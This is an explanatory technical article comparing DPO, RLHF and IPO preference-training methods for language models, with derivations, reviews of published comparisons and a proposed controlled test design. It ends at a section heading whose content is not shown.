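# Comparing DPO, RLHF and IPO in controlled experiments: how to run a fair test and what the existing studies show

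## The three methods and the question of which is better

In preference training, a late stage of language-model development, a model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The model can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to give useful answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, in which the model learns the form of a good reply from example responses. Somebody has to write those examples, though, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that judgements of relative quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

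Researchers often compare three methods of preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the oldest, first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on preference judgements. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which a Google DeepMind group proposed later that year, keeps DPO's general approach but changes its loss, the quantity that training minimises. The "human" in RLHF is partly historical, since most modern DPO data carry labels from a strong language model, according to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on RLHF.

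### What the methods share

All three methods treat the language model as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm of that probability is therefore a sum. DPO and IPO depend on the fact that a program can compute this sum for any given text without generating anything.

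The data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winner, l for loser). In the standard setup, the SFT model generates both responses and a labeller picks the better one.

The methods also share a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the policy should stay close to it. The distance between them is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy, where π and ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the policy close. A learned score is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and an unconstrained policy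 tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

### RLHF in two stages

The first stage fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r(x, y). Preference pairs contain no numbers, so the method needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between two scores:

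P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising, on average over the pairs,

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Only differences enter, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing.

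In the second stage the policy trains against the reward model. The objective is

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where the expectation runs over responses that the policy itself writes. The setting β (beta) is the regularisation strength: a large value keeps the policy near the reference model and a small one lets it chase reward. In each round the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, the program subtracts the KL penalty, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that better-scoring answers become more probable. Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this directly, because choosing a token is a discrete step through which no gradient passes.

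### How DPO follows from the same objective

The RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper, and DPO starts from it. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the whole objective is the average of r − β log(π/ref). Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the problem into

minimise the average of log( π(y|x) / (ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), repairs that, at the price of a term log Z(x) that does not depend on the policy. What remains is a true KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

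π_best(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). A one-point advantage in reward therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The step that Rafailov and colleagues took was to solve it for the reward:

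r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores such constants. Put the expression into that model and Z(x) cancels. What is left is a quantity that recurs in every comparison of these methods, the log-ratio gap:

gap = log(π(y_w|x) / ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / ref(y_l|x))

It measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The reward-model loss, rewritten in these terms, becomes a loss on the policy itself:

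DPO loss = −log σ(β × gap)

The gradient of this loss pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, weighting each pair by σ(−β × gap). Before training, the gap is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly weigh more than that, and the weight falls to about 5% once β × gap reaches 3. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting, the language model could degenerate. But the loss constrains only the gap, so the probability of the preferred response can also fall, as long as that of the rejected response falls faster. Lambert notes that this can happen in real runs.

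In principle, RLHF and DPO aim at the same policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, proves that the two objectives have the same optimal policy whenever the reward-model loss has a finite minimum, even if real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the proof assumes that the policy can take any probabilities and that both methods reach their optimum. Any real difference must come from finite data, from networks that cannot represent every policy, or from the path that training takes, and its size cannot be derived from algebra alone.

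### IPO

IPO keeps the log-ratio gap and replaces the logistic function with a square:

IPO loss = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

The gap is the same as in DPO. The term 1/(2τ) is its target, and τ (tau) is another name for the regularisation strength, so τ = 0.1 sets the target at 5 and τ = 1 sets it at 0.5. The square penalises a gap on either side of the target. If a pair's gap overshoots, the loss pulls the policy back towards the reference model, whereas under DPO a wider gap always lowers the pair's loss, though by less and less. Azar and colleagues wanted a loss that would still restrain the policy when the labels for a pair always agree. They derived it from an objective in which the probability of winning a comparison replaces the reward score.

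Setting β and τ to the same value does not give DPO and IPO the same regularisation. Suppose both are 0.1, and take a single pair of responses where labellers prefer one to the other 70% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest when the gap between the responses' log-ratios (policy to reference model) is log(0.7/0.3)/β, or about 8.5, while IPO's is lowest at (0.7 − 0.3)/(2τ), or 2. The notation adds to the confusion, since many papers also write β for IPO's constant, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) prints IPO's target as β/2.

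### Three differences under one name

A headline such as "DPO beats RLHF" usually runs together three choices that an experimenter could make separately.

The methods differ in where their responses come from as well as in their loss. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand, while online training samples them from the current policy, so the data change as the policy does. DPO and IPO began as offline methods, but their losses can also be used online. A program can sample two fresh responses, use a reward model or a preference model to pick the better one, and apply the same loss to the new pair. Tang and colleagues did this with IPO, changing only the source of the responses. On four public datasets, the online version generally reached higher win rates than the offline one at the same KL divergence. The loss was identical, so it cannot explain the gap. The experiments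 in *D2PO* (2024) found a similar advantage for DPO, where training on fresh responses labelled by a fixed reward model beat the standard offline version in all four settings. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, also samples fresh responses and used the same kind of fixed reward model, but it lost to standard DPO in two of the four settings, so fresh sampling alone does not ensure a better result.

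The remaining choice, which reinforcement learning algorithm to use, arises only in RLHF. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy and trains an extra "value network" to predict the reward still to come. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, has no value network and raises the probability of responses in proportion to their reward, often after subtracting a baseline. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many early projects used PPO because ChatGPT's developers were known to have used a variant of it, and later research showed that REINFORCE-style algorithms, which use less memory, were also promising. A poor result for PPO may therefore not apply to RLHF with other algorithms.

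| Method as run | What training optimises | Responses | Separate reward model or other labeller during training | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, original form | logistic loss on the gap | fixed set | no | no |
| IPO, original form | squared loss on the gap | fixed set | no | no |
| Online DPO or IPO | the same losses | fresh from the policy | yes | no |
| RLHF with PPO | reward minus KL penalty | fresh from the policy | yes | yes |
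| RLHF with GRPO or REINFORCE | reward minus KL penalty | fresh from the policy | yes | no |

The first and fourth rows differ in every column. Most published comparisons of "RLHF" and "DPO" are between these two rows, partly because PPO is designed to learn from the policy's own samples. Tang and colleagues write that it is not clear how to run PPO offline.

Reinforcement learning is now more common than DPO or IPO in leading post-training recipes. In a June 2026 conversation, Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers said that DPO "starts to disappear" from these recipes after DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), with preferences moving into the reward of the reinforcement learning stage. Amazon's open recipe of September 2026, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), fits that description. It has no DPO stage and ends with an RLHF stage that uses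 a Bradley-Terry reward model and GRPO. Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 still use DPO or a variant, but none of the recipes listed in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) has an IPO stage. A method's popularity is weak evidence of its quality. Much of this reinforcement learning trains on answers that a program can check, a use for which DPO was not designed.

### What the existing comparisons leave open

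The argument over DPO and reinforcement learning became public in late 2023, after open models trained with DPO began to do well. A newsletter post from that December, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, judged most of the early evidence inconclusive and asked for direct comparisons with shared code and detailed parameters. It also relayed the first win rates for DPO and IPO on the same dialogue data, which looked similar. The IPO paper provides no evidence on language models, which Azar and colleagues left to future work. Its experiments are bandit problems with a handful of possible actions.

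Much of the later work compares PPO with DPO and leaves out IPO, and the results conflict. Rafailov and colleagues had found DPO as good as PPO-based RLHF or better, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, reports that Xu and colleagues later found PPO superior with careful tuning, while Ivison and colleagues found that DPO can match it given high-quality preference data. In Ivison and colleagues' study, better data brought an improvement of 8%, against 2.5% for choosing PPO over DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), their paper, reports that they looked for good DPO settings by trying three values of β and three learning rates in pilot runs, then adopted a single configuration.

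In *Tulu 3* (2024), Lambert, Morrison and colleagues got about the same average score from DPO and PPO, with PPO slightly behind. They call the comparison untuned and think more tuning might well raise PPO's score. Their figures for machine time are more informative than their scores. PPO ran for roughly 28 hours on two nodes and DPO for about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about fourteen times as much. Using a method that needs so much more compute is justified only if it has a clear advantage, and a fair test has to be precise enough to detect one.

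Other work compares DPO with IPO and leaves out reinforcement learning. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned a family of offline losses on equal terms, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each in their main comparisons. After tuning, the other methods did about as well as DPO or worse. The researchers excluded online sampling to isolate the effect of the loss, so their result does not show how DPO or IPO compares with RLHF.

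Two studies come closer to a three-way test. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compares seventeen methods, including PPO, DPO and IPO, but it tests only one model size, runs DPO online and uses a model judge that is about 70% accurate. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) runs DPO and IPO on shared code at several model sizes and repeats many of the runs. However, it uses the same learning rate for every method and sets β = 0.1 for both DPO and IPO. For the reason given above, using the same β does not put them on equal terms. Its reinforcement learning runs cover only the two smallest models and use GRPO-type algorithms without a KL penalty, so they do not optimise the RLHF objective.

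*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) trained DPO on a dense grid of settings at several model sizes and found that the best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings do not transfer between datasets. When a comparison uses the same fixed settings for every method, one method can therefore lose only because those settings suited the other method better.

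None of these studies has all five of the controls that a fair test of the three methods needs:

1. A known true reward: the experimenter writes the scoring rule behind the labels, hides it from the methods, and grades the trained policies with it.
2. Matched data: every method starts from the same SFT model with the same prompts, pairs and labels, and any access to fresh responses is itself a controlled variable.
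3. Equal tuning: each method gets the same search effort, over its own learning rates and its own range of β or τ.
4. Repeated runs: each configuration runs with several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), to show how far results vary by chance.
5. Several model sizes: the whole comparison runs at more than one scale, with fresh tuning at each.

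## Where DPO and IPO should differ: labels that always agree

How DPO and IPO differ depends mainly on how consistently labellers agree about the same pair of responses. IPO's loss always has its minimum at a finite log-ratio gap. DPO's does too when labellers disagree, but it has no minimum when every label agrees. The case for IPO depends on this difference and on the claim that it matters when training real language models.

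### The argument against the logistic loss

Azar and colleagues start from an objective broad enough to cover all three methods:

maximise: average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − τ × KL(policy, reference)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the model that produced the training data, and Ψ (psi) is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Ψ turns each probability back into a difference between two reward scores. The result is the RLHF objective, which DPO shares. If Ψ is the identity function, which leaves the probability unchanged and gives IPO its name, the result is IPO's objective.

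The log-odds function has no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 95% to 98% increases the log-odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite. So if labellers always prefer y to y′, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data only with an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy then gives y′ a probability of zero. Changing β makes no difference, because the policy depends on the reward difference divided by β, which is still infinite.

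People seldom agree that completely, but having few labels per pair can make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer y, three labels will all agree about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out that practical datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few. They prove that if no two pairs share a response and the policy has a separate parameter for every response, every optimum of the DPO loss has an infinite gap on every pair. β can slow the growth of these gaps during training, but they are infinite at the optimum whatever its value.

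The slowing matters more in practice than in the proof, though. DPO's loss on a pair depends on β × gap, so a pair whose loss has fallen to 0.03 has a gap of about 3.5/β, which is 35 at β = 0.1 and 3.5 at β = 1. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, so β still restrains the policy.

### Why RLHF is partly protected

RLHF has the same problem in principle, since its reward model trains on the same logistic loss. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem in practice because the reward model fits the preference data imperfectly. Its scores stay finite, partly because developers deliberately regularise it, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

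Fisch and colleagues turned the idea into a method. They fitted an explicit reward model, then trained the policy offline so that its log-ratio gaps matched the reward model's score differences. This method did about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, and better than both DPO and IPO on biased data. The result supports having a separate reward model, but it isn't evidence for reinforcement learning because the method doesn't use it.

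The protection also depends on how long each model is trained. A reward model trained for long enough on single labels would drift towards infinite scores too, and a DPO run that stops early also fits its labels imperfectly. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can curb DPO's overfitting. Their experiments do not include RLHF.

### Two responses, worked through

Suppose a share p of labels favours the first of two responses, and measure the gap in that response's favour. The average losses are

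DPO: −p log σ(β × gap) − (1 − p) log σ(−β × gap)

IPO: p × (gap − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) × (gap + 1/(2τ))²

DPO's is lowest when σ(β × gap) = p. IPO's is lowest at the average of the two targets, +1/(2τ) and −1/(2τ), weighted by how often each occurs. Solving for the gap gives

best DPO gap = ln(p/(1 − p)) / β

best IPO gap = (p − 1/2) / τ

| Share of labels favouring the first response | DPO gap, β = 0.1 | IPO gap, τ = 0.1 | β at which DPO would match that IPO gap |
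|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 22.0 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 | 0.94 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.0 | none |

At p = 0.75, IPO multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 12 and DPO by about 59,000. No fixed conversion between β and τ removes this difference, because the β that matches a given τ rises as the labels agree more. When the labels are close to evenly split, the conversion is β = 4τ. This agrees with *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which shows that near the reference model each smooth loss in this family behaves like IPO's squared loss, with its own conversion factor.

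IPO's theoretical advantage appears only in the last row, and it is limited. Its finite target means τ still has an effect when labels are unanimous, but a small τ permits a nearly deterministic policy. For example, a gap of 5 multiplies the odds by 148, so a policy that starts at 50:50 ends up choosing the preferred response 99.3% of the time.

The same contrast holds with many responses. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO reduces to ordinary linear regression, with an explicit solution, when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to normalisation. DPO on the same policies is a logistic regression, and its coefficients grow without limit when the data are perfectly separable.

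### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few actions without a prompt. The policy was a softmax over three numbers, one each for actions a, b and c, and the reference policy was uniform. They trained the policy for 18,000 steps with each loss at several values of τ, which they also use for DPO's β, and ran every configuration with ten seeds.

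In the first experiment each pair appeared once: a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO converged to always choosing a at every setting, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform policy as τ rose. Minimising the IPO loss on these three pairs by hand gives probabilities for a of about 45% at τ = 1 and 96% at τ = 0.1. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wider family of losses and again found that, at β = 1, the logistic loss converged to a and the squared loss did not.

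The second experiment tested an action, c, that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drove c's probability to zero at every setting, whereas under IPO the drop depended on τ. They consider this the more common danger in real data, where many responses appear only once. But the dataset printed in the paper cannot have produced this result. It contains only two comparisons, a beating b and b beating a, so neither loss would change c's parameter. Presumably the runs included a comparison that c lost.

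A third experiment used four actions with known win probabilities, and some of the preferences were circular. At τ = 0.1, IPO chose the action that beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO chose one that beats one other action 99% of the time and loses to the other two. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure, but that explanation is incomplete. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that DPO's optimum generally has no closed form and is given only by a first-order condition. When all pairs are equally common, that condition ranks actions by their average win rate, so IPO's choice ranks first for DPO too. The difference must therefore have come from how often each pair appeared or from incomplete training.

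The first of the three experiments supports the theory most clearly. But unlike language-model training, it gives each action its own parameter and trains to convergence.

### What a finite gap leaves free

Both losses depend only on the gap between two responses. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, object that controlling this gap is not the same as staying close to the reference model. If training multiplies the probabilities of both responses by the same factor, the gap does not change, so the policy can move a long way while IPO's loss stays at its minimum. Azar and colleagues point out in their appendix that when the data do not cover every possible response, infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss.

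*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a small experiment. The researchers trained a recurrent network to choose paths through a small tree, using a single preference between two paths and three values of β. With only one preference, the labels always agree, and the network shares parameters across paths, as a language model does across responses. Under both DPO and IPO, much of the probability moved to paths that appeared nowhere in the preference data, and the preferred path could lose most of its own. IPO's finite target limited the gap between the two paths as designed, but it did not keep the policy near its starting point.

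### Evidence from language models

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, tested whether DPO overfits and IPO resists overfitting. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on about 5,200 conversations with either human labels or GPT-4 Turbo labels. They varied the amount of data and tested checkpoints during training. GPT-4 graded the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The scores are means of four runs, and the starting model scored 6.75.

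With the default β = 0.1 for both methods, IPO did the opposite of what its theory predicts. Its score on human labels fell from 6.93 with a quarter of the data to 5.48 with all of it, and its score on GPT-4 Turbo's labels fell from 6.95 to 5.13. DPO's scores stayed between 6.5 and 7.0 throughout. Devanathan and colleagues then tried eleven values of β for each method on the full human-labelled set. DPO's score rose to 7.18 and IPO's to 7.11, and neither method showed overfitting at later checkpoints.

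The training losses are more informative than the scores. At β = 0.1, DPO's loss on human labels ended at 0.031, equivalent to a gap of about 35 for a single pair. The gap had widened much as Azar and colleagues predicted, yet the score hardly changed between the halfway point (6.74) and the end (6.72). DPO improved with weaker regularisation; its best β was 0.00625, sixteen times smaller than the default. After tuning, IPO's losses at the first checkpoint were about 25 times smaller, which suggests a target about five times smaller and so stronger regularisation. IPO's collapse at the default setting therefore looks like the result of a badly chosen τ.

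Still, the study is a weak test of the theory. With one label per pair, agreement within each pair is always complete, so adding more pairs does not change it. Also, when Devanathan and colleagues reversed 75% of the human labels, DPO's score fell only from 6.72 to 6.58 (they did not run IPO on the reversed labels). A benchmark this insensitive to the labels is unlikely to detect overfitting to them.

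The best evidence for IPO comes from the larger experiment in the *Scaling Laws* study. Rafailov, Chittepu and their co-authors trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, with seven values of β for each loss. All the losses led to over-optimisation, with the win rate rising and then falling as the policy moved away from the reference model. When regularisation was weak, the best checkpoint often came just a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate showed little or no decline.

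Part of that advantage follows from the settings. The study compares the losses at equal β and writes IPO's target as 1/β, so at 75% agreement the gap that minimizes DPO's loss is about 2.2 times the gap that minimizes IPO's. A policy trained with IPO would therefore move less at the same β even if the loss had no special resistance to overfitting, and it may never move far enough to reach the decline.

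Tang and colleagues instead compared the losses at equal KL divergence. They had an 11-billion-parameter preference model relabel a set of summaries, trained smaller policies on the new labels, and used the same model as the judge. DPO and IPO reached similar peaks at a similar KL divergence, and both declined beyond it. The best β was about 10 for DPO and about 1 for IPO (τ = 0.5 in the notation used here). On this evidence, IPO's apparent resistance is mostly due to how β is scaled, and tuning β can reproduce it in DPO.

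Two smaller comparisons also fail to show an advantage for IPO. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on mathematics and then ran each method on an unrelated preference dataset. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 64.8% to 58.9% under DPO and 58.5% under IPO. On HellaSwag, a separate common-sense benchmark, IPO lost less than DPO (2.4 points against 4.0), but the settings were fixed and the paper promotes a rival method. *POPri* (2025), which trains a language model to write synthetic data using feedback from private devices, tried IPO to fix DPO's overfitting. IPO did not fix it, and next-token accuracy was worse.

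Despite these results, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives the original advice to use IPO for noisy labels, for runs where DPO overfits, and for training that needs several passes over the data. Its sample configuration sets β to 0.1, the value at which IPO collapsed on Zephyr-7B.

### A test that could decide the matter

None of these language-model studies varies label agreement, the quantity on which the theory depends. A controlled test can set it directly, because the experimenter knows the true reward and can draw as many labels per pair as needed. Three things should vary independently:

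- The true share of labels favouring the better response, for example 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 1.
- The number of labels drawn for each pair, for example 1, 5 and 20.
- The number of passes over the data, for example 1, 3 and 10.

If extra labels added training steps, the test would mix the effect of agreement with that of training time. Weighting the two possible orderings of a pair by their share of the labels avoids this, because each pair then counts once per pass. If the true probability of preferring one response is 0.8, a single label is always unanimous, five labels are unanimous about a third of the time, and twenty almost never are. If false unanimity harms DPO, the harm should shrink as the number of labels per pair grows.

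Real unanimity needs separate treatment, because if everyone prefers y for being much better, driving the probability of y′ to zero doesn't reduce true reward, however far it moves the policy. The loss of true reward should be greatest when about 60% of people prefer the better response and each pair has only one label. About 40% of the labels then favour the worse response, and for those pairs DPO pushes the probability of the better one towards zero.

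The experiment should measure the true reward of fresh responses, alongside the gap and the KL divergence. How well a policy fits the labels is a poor substitute for true reward. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which replaces yes-or-no labels with graded ones, includes a bandit experiment with 100 actions. In that experiment, a cautious variant of DPO fitted the data distribution accurately but favoured low-reward actions, while ordinary DPO gave some probability to high-reward ones.

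An RLHF arm could test the claim about imperfect reward models. The experimenter would train one reward model briefly and another until its loss on single labels is close to zero, then run the same reinforcement learning against each. If Azar and colleagues are right, the policy trained against the second reward model should lose much of RLHF's protection.

If IPO's claim is right, its lead over DPO should grow with more passes and shrink with more labels per pair. A constant lead would suggest some other cause, such as better settings. The most damaging result for IPO's claim would be for DPO, with a tuned β and early stopping, to match the true reward of an equally well-tuned IPO after ten passes on single labels. The finite target would then have no practical advantage over a stopping rule.

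## Where RLHF and DPO should differ: models too limited to represent the right answer

The proof that RLHF and DPO aim at the same policy assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses. A real network can't, because it has a fixed number of parameters, and changing them to make one response more probable also changes the probabilities of many others. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the correct reward or the best policy. More data can't fix this, because training only searches among those settings. RLHF has two models that can be misspecified, the reward model and the policy, while DPO has only the policy, so the two methods can produce different policies even with perfect data.

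### When both models are adequate

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis of these limits in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They score each policy by its value, which is the RLHF objective computed with the true reward. A method that scores higher achieves a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but not necessarily a higher reward.

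The derivation of DPO holds exactly if preference data are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy model can represent the optimal policy. RLHF then learns the true reward differences, and DPO fits the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/ref), to the same differences, so both reach the policy with the highest value.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, arguing that the two methods optimise different objectives if the reference model disfavours the preferred response strongly enough. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected response ten times as probable as the preferred one, and the preferred one's reward is one point higher, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by only 2.7. It therefore still favours the rejected response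 by almost four to one. But by the paper's own equations, DPO's loss is lowest at the same odds. Yang and colleagues have found a real limitation of strong regularisation, but it applies equally to both methods.

Two methods with the same end point can still give different results after a short training run. Shi and colleagues show that online DPO, with suitable response sampling, approximately maximises the same value as RLHF, but the approximation can be poor when rewards are large or the policy fits them badly.

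### The four cases

| Reward model | Policy | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| adequate | adequate | equal |
| adequate | too limited | RLHF at least as good |
| too limited | adequate | DPO at least as good |
| too limited | too limited | either can win; equal if both can express exactly the same rewards |

A single example from the paper's proofs explains most of this table. Actions a and b have a true reward of 1, action c has a reward of 0, and the reference model chooses among the three uniformly. The limited model describes actions by features that place c exactly halfway between a and b, so the score it gives c is always the average of the scores it gives a and b. The figures below use β = 0.1.

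**Only the policy is too limited.** The policy can make c rare only by strongly favouring one of the good actions over the other. In DPO's labels, a and b are tied, and each beats c 73% of the time. Raising a's score above c's would fit the labels comparing a with c better, but it would push b's score below c's by the same amount and fit the labels comparing b with c worse. These effects cancel, so DPO stays at the uniform policy, whose value is 0.67. RLHF first learns the true rewards, then searches the available policies for the one with the highest value. That policy chooses one of the good actions more than 99.99% of the time and has a value of 0.89.

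Both methods have to compromise here, but by different criteria. DPO picks the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, while RLHF picks the policy that scores best under its learned reward. When that reward is correct, no other policy in the same class does better. Fresh samples do not necessarily help DPO. In a version of the example with a larger reward and a bounded policy, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO also ends up at the uniform policy, even with a sampler designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective.

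**Only the reward model is too limited.** The reward model has the halfway restriction and the policy has none. The best-fitting reward is the same for all three actions, so RLHF's second stage has nothing to optimise and leaves the policy at the reference model. DPO fits the preferences with the unrestricted policy and divides nearly all the probability evenly between a and b, for a value of 0.96. RLHF does worse because it learns about preferences only through the reward model, which fails to capture that a and b are both preferred to the third action.

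**The reward model and the policy are both too limited.** If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy can imply, RLHF and offline DPO fit the same set of rewards with the same loss and end at the same policy. Online DPO can do better than both. With rewards of 24, 12 and 0 for actions a, b and c, and β = 1, offline DPO chooses the best action about 59% of the time and online DPO about 87%. Offline DPO does worse because fitting the comparison between b and c raises b's probability at the expense of a's. Online DPO samples that comparison less often as its policy moves towards a. However, online DPO also receives new labels from the true preferences, which RLHF with a fixed reward model does not.

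When the reward model and the policy have different limits, either RLHF or DPO can do better. Shi and colleagues prove this with constructed examples, which give little evidence of how large or how common such differences are. In one example, the reward model can express only a single, incorrect reward, which favours response a over response b. The error happens to move probability away from a third response, c, so RLHF reaches a value of 0.73 against DPO's 0.67. In another, a richer reward model exaggerates the true reward and RLHF overshoots. DPO does better there, but calculating the two values gives a difference of only about five millionths.

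### Which model is more likely to fall short

Developers have often used a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Based on size alone, we would expect the reward model to be the weak point and DPO to have the advantage.

But the policy has the harder task. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so the best probability for a token depends on how well the response is likely to turn out after it. In the optimal policy, each token that does not end the response has the value

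value of a token = β log(average of exp(value of the next token / β))

where the average runs over the next tokens that the reference model might write. The value of the last token is the reward itself. A simple rule for judging whole responses can therefore become a complicated rule for choosing tokens, because it gets mixed up with the reference model's habits. Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size, which favours RLHF. This is a plausible argument about a tendency, and it does not establish which model falls short in any particular training run.

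The labels may also depart from the Bradley-Terry model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) reports simulations in which this hurts DPO more than RLHF, provided the reward model is large enough. That result is hard to reconcile with Azar and colleagues' proof that the two methods fit the same loss and so share an optimum even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### Limited data

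Even when the reward model and the policy can both represent the truth, they may need different amounts of data to learn it. Suppose the network describes a response by d features, and the true reward depends on only k of them. Reward learning can then succeed with less data by favoring rules that use few features. The policy's target may depend on all d features, because it also includes the value of what comes next.

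Shi and colleagues prove a gap for a task with two-token responses, built so that the value of the second token depends on every feature of the first. They measure the average squared error in reward differences over n preference pairs:

reward learning: error of order k log d / n

DPO: error of order d / n

With d = 100, k = 5 and n = 100,000, the error is about 0.00023 for reward learning and 0.001 for DPO, roughly four times as large. These figures ignore the constants, which the theorem does not specify. With d = 1,000, k = 50 and the same n, the formulas give 0.0035 and 0.01. However, the proof that DPO can do no better than d/n requires n to be of order d² log d. This is about 46,000 pairs for d = 100 but about 7 million for d = 1,000, so 100,000 pairs would be far too few in the second case.

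The assumption that few features matter has some support. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Yao and colleagues in which a reward model on top of a frozen network worked well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. But the estimator that reaches the faster rate is hard to compute, because it must consider only rules with at most k features, and there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 features from 100. A practical alternative, which penalises large weights, has a guarantee of order √(k log d / n), or 0.015 in this example, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. Ordinary reward-model training neither limits the number of features nor penalises large weights, and its guarantee is of order d/n, the same as DPO's.

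The theorem about the final policies is even less decisive. For d = 100, k = 5 and n = 100,000, it bounds RLHF's shortfall from the best possible value at no more than about 0.15 and DPO's at no less than about 0.1, again ignoring constants. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish which policy is better. The theory gives a good reason why reward learning could need less data, but it doesn't show that RLHF as developers normally run it has this advantage.

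### The experiment on GPT-2 Large

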